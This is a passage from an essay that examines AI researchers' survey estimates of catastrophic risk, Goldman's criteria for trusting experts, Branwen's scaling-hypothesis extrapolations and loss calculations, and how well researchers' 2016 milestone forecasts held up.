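Grace's team writes individually to everyone it can reach who published at certain venues in the previous year. In 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 responded. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. An analysis of 199 surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison, found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for invitation lists this long.

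The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who worry about extinction or putting off those who don't. The team also offered participants about $50 each and sent many reminders. Before each survey, volunteers talked through the questions so that the team could find misunderstandings. Each respondent received a random selection of questions, and the team randomly varied the wording of some questions to measure how much it affected the answers.

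To forecast dates, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averages the curves year by year. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers depended heavily on the question's wording.

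The team reports the median and mean probability of catastrophe, and the share of respondents whose answers were above some threshold. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median. If the most worried tenth of respondents all raised their answers from 50% to 99%, the mean would rise by about 5 percentage points and the median would stay the same.

### What researchers say about catastrophe

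Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they saw one of three wordings and estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

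| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The estimate in the third row can't be higher than the one in the second if both are right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The estimates are therefore imprecise, perhaps by a factor of two. The error would have to be much larger than that for them to be compatible with a profession that sees no danger.

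In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who holds both views could honestly tell a newspaper that AI will probably turn out well, much as Fermi called the chance of a chain reaction remote when he meant 10%.

Surveys by other teams found related worries, though not always as strong. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in a 2019 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

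More researchers worry about harms short of extinction than about extinction itself. The 2023 survey listed eleven possible problems, and 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for authoritarian control and for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. Respondents could be very concerned about a problem because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these answers aren't forecasts.

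In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They disagreed about which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, with 35% choosing slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The difference from the 35% of 2023 may not reflect a change of mind, since a researcher could want the leading laboratories to slow down and still welcome faster progress elsewhere. How well the result represents the profession also depends on how the organisers chose their sample and how many people declined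 to answer. A preference for slowing down doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster.

### What the answers do to the charge of placating

Branwen's argument holds only if researchers talk about the future mainly to calm people and protect the status quo. Researchers with that aim should report a tiny probability of extinction even in an anonymous survey, because the survey team will publish the totals. But for every wording of the question, at least 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey answers can show that this assumption is false even if they are only rough guesses.

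Some researchers now give warnings under their own names. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They were self-selected, so the statement doesn't show what the typical employee thinks, but it's hard to describe it as placating the public.

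The surveys also give Branwen some support. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though GPT-3 and ChatGPT were released during that period. The mean, however, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 while public alarm about AI grew, so respondents weren't simply repeating the news. But researchers could be honest about their worries and still give much the same answer whatever the evidence. The surveys are therefore better evidence against Branwen's claim about motives than against his claim that researchers' statements don't depend on the truth.

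### Who answers, and how carefully

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey didn't take part. One reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, looked at it and declined. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

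AI Impacts has several replies. Only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower participation would have reduced the overall estimate.

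These checks are better at ruling out an excess of worried respondents than a boycott by people like Dietterich. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would drop from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation leaves out everyone who never opened the survey.

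A stronger bias would still leave many worried researchers. If people who give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 38% in the survey would correspond to about 23% of those invited. If they were five times as likely, it would correspond to about 11%. Self-selection could therefore greatly exaggerate how common the worry is, but only an enormous bias could produce the 38% if almost no researchers were worried.

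Dietterich also objected that some questions make respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. That objection is fair for the question in the table's first row, but the three extinction questions don't contain the assumption, and even more respondents answered those with at least 10%. However, AI Impacts acknowledges that the extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which humans survive. Some respondents may have had those futures in mind, so the numbers aren't estimates of the chance of literal extinction.

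A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team describes the results as very different from the picture of a field fixated on extinction. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. The two surveys' results don't conflict, because a person can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and also think that AI has a 5% chance of ending human civilisation.

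Some respondents may also have put little thought into their probabilities. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and people who rarely think about small probabilities may type 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be an odd way to express a tiny chance. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. These points make it unlikely that all the answers are careless mistakes, but they don't show that anybody can tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 2% chance.

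### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge the matter herself. She might consider their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice has trouble using experts' arguments directly because she often can't tell whether the premises are true or support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn from how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more, though a polished debater may only seem to. Public debates provide more of this evidence than surveys, whose answers are mostly numbers without arguments. When Yudkowsky asked a panel what AI couldn't do within two years, the panelists fell silent, which gave the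 audience a reason to doubt them.

Goldman, too, gives agreement less weight when people copy one another, as when a guru's followers believe whatever he says or a rumour is merely repeated. The surveys meet this standard fairly well because respondents answer separately and disagree widely, although reading the same material may still push their answers in the same direction. Surveys also include researchers who never speak to journalists. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of one survey of AI researchers, who complain that the range of opinion is "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

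Credentials are the hardest test for the surveys to meet. For Goldman, a credential shows that established authorities found someone competent in the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A paper at a leading conference certifies competence in AI research but not in forecasting catastrophes, for which no credential exists. Goldman also distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who know many of the right answers in a field, from experts in a weak sense, who at least know the evidence and what others make of it. Few respondents may be experts on AI risk even in the weak sense, since only about one in ten had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts cites that figure to show that activists didn't take over the survey, but it also means that most of the researchers were giving opinions on something they had not studied closely.

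AI researchers gain money and prestige when their field grows, so those who report a serious chance of disaster are usually speaking against their own interest, which makes their warnings more credible. Employment does seem to affect some opinions. In the survey that Tech Brew describes, 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were even more likely than the public to want the creators' explicit permission. But on extinction, the industry and academic groups in Grace's 2023 survey both had medians of at least 5%. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the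 money paying respondents to reduce bias.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices can't reliably use tests like these to get from doubt to a better justified judgement, because applying the tests well requires the expertise they lack. The objection is strongest for tests based on arguments and credentials. A novice would already need to know a good deal about both machine learning and extinction risk to tell whether having published a machine-learning paper qualifies someone to estimate that risk.

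A novice needs less knowledge to judge researchers by their track record. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can, perhaps only later. In 2023 an outsider had no good way to judge whether AI would soon be able to build an entire payment website, but once the forecast date arrives she can see whether it can. After enough such forecasts, she can score the researchers without understanding how the systems work. Nobody can usefully score estimates of extinction, so such a record can cover only what AI can do and smaller harms.

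## How far scaling has borne the hypothesis out

Much of Branwen's case against AI researchers depends on the scaling hypothesis being right, because only then did the researchers who dismissed it misread the most important trend in their field. If it is wrong, their doubts were reasonable and his case is much weaker. Since 2020, developers have spent enough on larger models to test the hypothesis seriously.

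### Extrapolating the loss

Branwen started from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3 models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss per token and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. Branwen imagined a successor trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Since 1,000^(−0.048) is about 0.72, its loss would be 28% lower, or 1.24.

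Branwen also estimated how much compute it would take to predict text as well as a person. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, which puts the human loss at about 0.86. The exponent relating loss to compute is so small that halving the loss takes roughly two million times the compute. Branwen's figure was 2.2 million.

Branwen gave two dates for reaching that level. If the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, someone would get there in 2027. The other date, 2038, is when the necessary run would cost about $1 billion, down from about $10 trillion at 2020 prices, if better hardware and algorithms kept halving the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible.

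The first date was based on compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year, but growth has been slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so the thousandfold step took about five years. At fivefold growth a year, the 2.2-million-fold step would come around 2030. But about a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

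### Bits, nats and the human level

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two numbers are in different units. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. Branwen calculated the 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, so it is in bits.

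The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, and Brown and colleagues were extending their curve. The formula for that curve gives about 1.76 nats for a model with GPT-3's compute. GPT-2's loss was 2.30 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by about 25% rather than 50%. This comparison is approximate because the two models may have been tested on different texts.

Branwen asked what another 30% reduction in loss would bring, given how much the model had gained from a 50% reduction. With the units corrected, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 lowered the loss by 25%, and the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower it by a further 28%. The mistake made his argument look weaker than it was, because if the first reduction was enough to produce few-shot learning, the second could plausibly produce something just as striking.

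His figure for human performance has a similar problem. The tests he consulted measured perplexity, and twice a person's perplexity is not the same as twice a person's loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss by only 0.69 nats, to 1.04. According to the formula, that would take about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, which fivefold annual growth would reach around 2027.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Loss from the formula, in nats per token | What it represents |
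|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | GPT-3 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | The successor Branwen imagined |
| 1,600 | 1.22 | A run as large as Grok 4's |
| 42,000 | 1.04 | Half of GPT-3's perplexity |
| 2,200,000 | 0.86 | Half of GPT-3's loss |

Branwen's other estimate of human performance is 0.7 bits per character, which GPT-3 had already reached in 2020. His estimates of the compute needed to match humans therefore range from no more than GPT-3 used to 2.2 million times as much, depending on which figure he uses for human performance. The dates derived from these estimates don't deserve much confidence.

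The formula may also fail at this scale. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws eventually contradict each other. Because they expected training data to grow slowly, the law for compute ends up predicting a lower loss than the law for data allows. The curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in the compute. They expected their laws to break down at or before that point, and GPT-3 was already close to it. They also suggested that 1.7 nats might be the true randomness of the text, in which case no model could reach 1.24. Later researchers found that data should grow faster than Kaplan's team had assumed, which removes much of the contradiction. But Branwen was still extending the curve a thousandfold past the point by which its discoverers expected it to break down.

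### What happened to the loss after GPT-3

Few companies publish the loss of their best models, so for years outsiders couldn't check whether the curve had continued. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5. It had tested them all on the same sample of its own computer code, which was kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

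Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the data as evidence that pretraining still produces gains, which many people had suspected it no longer did. This seems right, at least for code. But the figures show loss by date, not by compute, so they can't show whether the models followed a power law. The loss might have fallen faster because OpenAI used more compute, found better data or improved its methods, and only using more compute is scaling in the narrow sense.

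Better data seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the largest runs used less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and the scores were noisy.

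Small experiments can also understate the benefit of new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithms help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that buys more chips therefore gets more out of its algorithms too, so nobody can cleanly separate the gains from chips and the gains from algorithms.

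*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching a leading Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That was roughly half the compute used for GPT-3, and it cost about $0.5 million. Magic's results also suggest that the percentage reduction in loss from each tenfold increase in compute shrinks at larger scales. On research papers the models had not seen, two successive tenfold increases each lowered the loss by about 12%, but the third lowered it by only 6%. The loss could be approaching the limit set by the randomness of the text, or the largest run could simply have been disappointing.

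The loss has kept falling, as the hypothesis requires. But a forecaster who relied only on Branwen's formula would have missed the improvements in data and methods that let a 2026 model do far more than GPT-3 with the same compute.

### Which abilities a lower loss brings

A steady fall in loss matters only if models become more capable as a result. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth loss curve may not show sudden changes in capability, just as a chart of economic growth doesn't show which technologies people invented. Branwen admitted this too.

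The blogger nostalgebraist developed this into an objection in an unfinished essay signed nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepts that loss will keep falling, that it might reach the limit set by randomness, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. But he doubts that models will become smarter fast enough to matter. Scaling is important if a noticeable gain takes ten times the compute, but nobody will ever see that gain if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about might all come only with the last tiny fraction of a bit of reduction in loss.

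Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, but nost questioned how much its tests showed. On most of them, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than the tests measured, or its extra size had improved it very little. He also suspected that the examples in the prompt mostly served to indicate which task GPT-3 should do. Nobody learns French from a hundred sentences, so examples that improve a model's translations must be prompting it to use French it already knows. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often had not attempted a translation.

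This explanation fits translation better than it fits the puzzles that required removing stray symbols from words, because GPT-3's training data can't have contained many of those. But it still weakens the claim that a new kind of learning appeared at GPT-3's size.

From this, nost predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal". They would make the same absurd mistakes less often but remain weak at abstract reasoning. Before he published the draft, he added that he no longer endorsed all of it. He also noted early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities improved suddenly in models of around 100 billion parameters.

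His prediction about reasoning was wrong for the AI systems of 2026, which solve research problems in mathematics. It may have been less wrong for models trained only to predict text, because developers now also train their systems in other ways. He was right that loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Branwen never claimed otherwise.

### Whether anything could refute the strong version

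The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that no result could count against the strong scaling hypothesis, at least as people usually state it. Researchers can test the weak version, that loss falls as a power law of compute, by training a larger model, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting unless a lower loss makes models more capable. The strong version adds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. It doesn't specify which abilities or when, so if an ability fails to appear, proponents can always say that the model wasn't large enough.

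Some sudden jumps may also result from how researchers score tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting only fully correct answers can therefore make a steady improvement look like the sudden appearance of an ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite experiments in which apparent leaps in arithmetic disappeared when researchers gave credit for nearly correct answers. They also doubt that existing tests measure abilities that AI systems really have, since we lack a good theory of how such abilities develop.

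The criticism is fair when applied to the slogan that scaling will eventually produce intelligence, because that claim has no deadline and so no failure could refute it. It is less fair to Branwen's version, which doesn't require abilities to be unpredictable, and Branwen regretted that nobody could predict them.

Evidence can also support or weaken a hypothesis that isn't strictly refutable. If networks needed new ideas rather than more scale, models would have been far more likely to improve little after a thousandfold increase in compute. They improved enormously, so the evidence favours scaling, but it is unclear how strongly because developers also introduced many new ideas over the same years.

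Branwen complains that confident researchers can't name a fact that would change their minds. He set himself a partial test in 2022, when he wrote that scaling might finally disappoint over the following two years. He has not said how large a failure would lead him to abandon the hypothesis.

### Running out of text

A developer who runs out of data cannot keep following a scaling law, even a correct one. Under the rule Kaplan and colleagues proposed, data has to grow only slowly as compute increases, so a model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute would need about 50 times its data, or some 15 trillion tokens. Under the later rule that data and model size should grow together, data grows with the square root of compute, so the same model would need about 1,500 times GPT-3's data, or roughly 445 trillion tokens. For comparison, Brown and colleagues had about 410 billion tokens left after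 filtering four years of a large public web archive.

Developers can get more out of the text they have. GPT-3's training already went through Wikipedia more than three times. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data selection can replace a large amount of compute, and more efficient methods reach a given loss with less of every input. None of this creates new information about the world, so a limit on human text would still restrict what a model could learn from pretraining. OpenAI's figures give no sign that the limit had slowed progress on code by late 2026.

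Developers have also found ways to train models without more human text. They can train a model on its own attempts at mathematics problems or programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the model can produce as many attempts as the developer will pay for.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer a question, so they can use more compute at that point as well as during training.

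OpenAI's charts for o1, its first model of this kind, show both effects on a difficult school mathematics competition. Using a hundred times as much compute on each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about a third to two thirds.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because developers were starting from so little of it. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, judging by a chart it published for Grok 4. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute. The roughly equal split also means that only about half of Grok 4's training compute belongs in Branwen's formula, which covers only pretraining. Run-time compute has a different drawback, since the user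 or the developer must pay for it again with every question.

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can reasonably count these methods as a success, because both are general and improve as developers add compute. Developers did not have to build the separate modules for memory, planning and arithmetic that the weak hypothesis Branwen attributed to DeepMind would have suggested. Branwen had never said that pretraining would be enough by itself. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that getting models to reason step by step in an "inner-monologue" was already producing striking gains, and he expected more.

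The strong hypothesis holds that sophisticated behaviour appears by itself as networks grow, but long, reliable reasoning did not appear in text predictors from growth alone. Developers had to choose a new training signal, which works best where someone can check the answers. Run-time compute is also separate from network growth, because it is used after training.

Given these gains, the evidence now favours the broader claim that general learning methods keep improving as developers add compute over the claim that a larger network and more data are enough. A forecaster who tracked budgets and chips would have predicted the direction of progress correctly, but one who tracked only the pretraining curve would have missed much of what happened.

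### The AAAI survey and the mathematics of 2026

Many researchers still doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough to produce AGI. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

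By the end of 2026, AI had done things that many people would have thought scaled-up language models could not do. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

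These results show that AI systems can produce original reasoning at the highest level, at least where a proof can be checked. It was wrong to doubt scaling on the grounds that neural networks only repeat their training data. But the AAAI question was about AGI, which requires more than mathematics.

Performance on easy problems is less impressive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find simple. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated attempts and slight variations. In 2021, nost had predicted something like this, writing that better models would fail less often but just as absurdly.

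Respondents could also disagree about what the survey question counts as a current approach. A respondent who had pretraining in mind could say that reinforcement learning and long reasoning were the missing ingredients, and that the results of 2026 support their doubts. Those results are much harder to reconcile with the doubts of someone who already included those methods. Because the question also had no deadline, the 76% have not been proved wrong, but the evidence against them has grown.

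### Branwen's own forecasts

Branwen criticizes researchers for ignoring their failed predictions, so his own record is worth checking. Nobody can give most of his forecasts a Brier score, because he attached no probabilities to them. Some later verdicts on his forecasts, including those about agents and robust vision models, come from notes that he or an editor added to the essays.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
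|---|---|---|
| Developers will use 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 2020 | Right |
| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | 2020 | Wrong |
| Rivals will not try to overtake OpenAI until it is too late | 2020 | Wrong |
| Large multimodal models may become the core of agents trained on thousands of tasks | 2020 | Largely right |
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | 2022 | Wrong |
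| AI will soon generate convincing video, and eventually music | 2022 | Right |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | 2022 | Unproven in 2025 |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | 2022 | Right, though he named no date |

Branwen forecast agents in some detail, describing a model 100 times GPT-3's size that learns from text, video and robotics data and forms the core of a system trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. An October 2025 note on this forecast reads "Roughly, yes". But he had phrased it as a question about what an arms race might lead to, and he thought such a race was unlikely. He deserves credit for foreseeing how the technology could develop, but not for predicting that companies would develop it that way so soon.

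He expected Google's laboratories to hold back because they didn't believe in scaling, and he thought other companies lacked the courage to act on their beliefs. By 2022 he was reporting that DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the boom in compute, but estimates that it used only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI's best-resourced rivals were Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. The largest data centre at the time could train more than 20 models on the scale of GPT-4 every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

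Branwen also underestimated China, which he called "overrated probably" in 2022. The leading open models that Magic chose to compare with its own in 2026 included several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

He admits that his forecast about big companies was his "most important wrong prediction", and says most researchers haven't admitted their own mistakes. He doesn't feel bad about the error because, he says, nobody could have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be or how its success would panic OpenAI's competitors. He may be right, but those researchers could say much the same about GPT-3.

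His worst mistakes were about companies and governments rather than technology. In 2020 he had some evidence for his view of OpenAI's rivals, since five months after GPT-3 appeared nobody else had trained a comparable model larger than 17 billion parameters. But he also took the disdain for scaling that researchers expressed on Twitter as a sign of what their employers would do. Researchers' public comments turned out to be a poor guide to the future, as he himself had argued. These mistakes matter more for AI risk than an error about a benchmark would, because companies racing one another have less time to find out whether their systems are safe.

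## Whether researchers forecast from a model and learn from errors

Branwen says AI researchers have no coherent model of progress and do not learn when their predictions fail. Grace's team has asked researchers many of the same survey questions since 2016, and some of the forecast dates have passed, so the surveys can be used to check both claims.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) acknowledged a reason to doubt expert forecasts: in a long study of political forecasting, experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they argued that progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular, even where single breakthroughs were unpredictable, and that AI researchers might be able to use that regularity. Many of the forecasts could also be checked within a decade, which would show how reliable the experts were.

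### The forecasts of 2016

In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Besides questions about human-level AI, the survey asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker. At least 24 randomly assigned respondents estimated when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. On average, the researchers expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years.

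Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each milestone, he compared the year by which the typical respondent gave it a 50% chance of being feasible with the year in which he judged that AI had reached it. The researchers' date was too early for six milestones and too late for six, so they had no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. Their errors were also small, and only one milestone fell outside the range they had given. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by the time he graded the forecasts. Their date for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

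The researchers look like good forecasters on these results, but how good depends on how one grades their forecasts, what one compares them with, and which of their answers one uses.

### Disputed grades and a fair baseline

Feasibility is hard to judge from outside because a laboratory may be able to do something and never try. No leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds, so the researchers' one bad miss may partly reflect a lack of interest. Other milestones are also hard to judge. In the strategy game StarCraft, DeepMind's program could beat 99.8% of human players but not the very best. Language models could write a sorting program in Python, but they had seen such programs in training, and the question described a system that had only a specification and some examples. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted the milestone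 of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in March 2020, while Alexander still listed it as unmet three years later.

A separate scoring from February 2023 counted ten milestones as met and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. The scorer looked up the chance the researchers had given each milestone of becoming feasible within five and a half years, and generally rounded it down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Poker was assigned 90%, seven milestones 50% and the other 24 10%. The researchers had judged the overall pace about right, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

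The score is sensitive to single grades. A milestone forecast at 10% adds 0.81 to the total if it was met and 0.01 if it wasn't, so changing one such grade moves the average over 32 milestones by 0.025. This scorer did not count the history essay as met, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's attempts 9 out of 20 or lower. Counting it, as Alexander did, raises the score to 0.24.

Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and someone who picked among 10%, 50% and 90% at random would have averaged 0.36. Both scores are easy to beat because most of the milestones had not arrived. A harder comparison is with a forecaster who knows roughly how many milestones to expect but not which ones. The researchers' own answers implied that about nine of the 32 would arrive, or 28%. A forecaster who gave every milestone that chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good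 as the researchers' score. If the essay milestone counts as met, this forecaster scores 0.23 and narrowly beats the researchers.

The researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. Shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random worsens the score from 0.21 to about 0.27 on average. The scorer tried one shuffle, which was unlucky and scored 0.31. The researchers knew barely enough about the order to make up for the risk of committing themselves to specific tasks. Their main success was estimating how much would happen overall, which nobody else is on record as having done for these milestones in 2016.

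Even the best-known accurate forecast, for the history essay, depends on which answers one uses. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. Alexander's date of 2023 is the median from people who named years. Grace and colleagues combined both groups and published 2026. The method of averaging also matters. For Atari, Grace and colleagues published a figure of about nine years, or 2025, but Zhang and colleagues combined the same respondents' answers differently and got late 2033.

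### The same questions in 2022

Grace's team repeated the 32 questions, with the same wording, in the summer of 2022. Only about 6% of the respondents had taken part in 2016. This time, by Alexander's grading, nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers forecast, and none arrived on time or late.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Met, as Alexander judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
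| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
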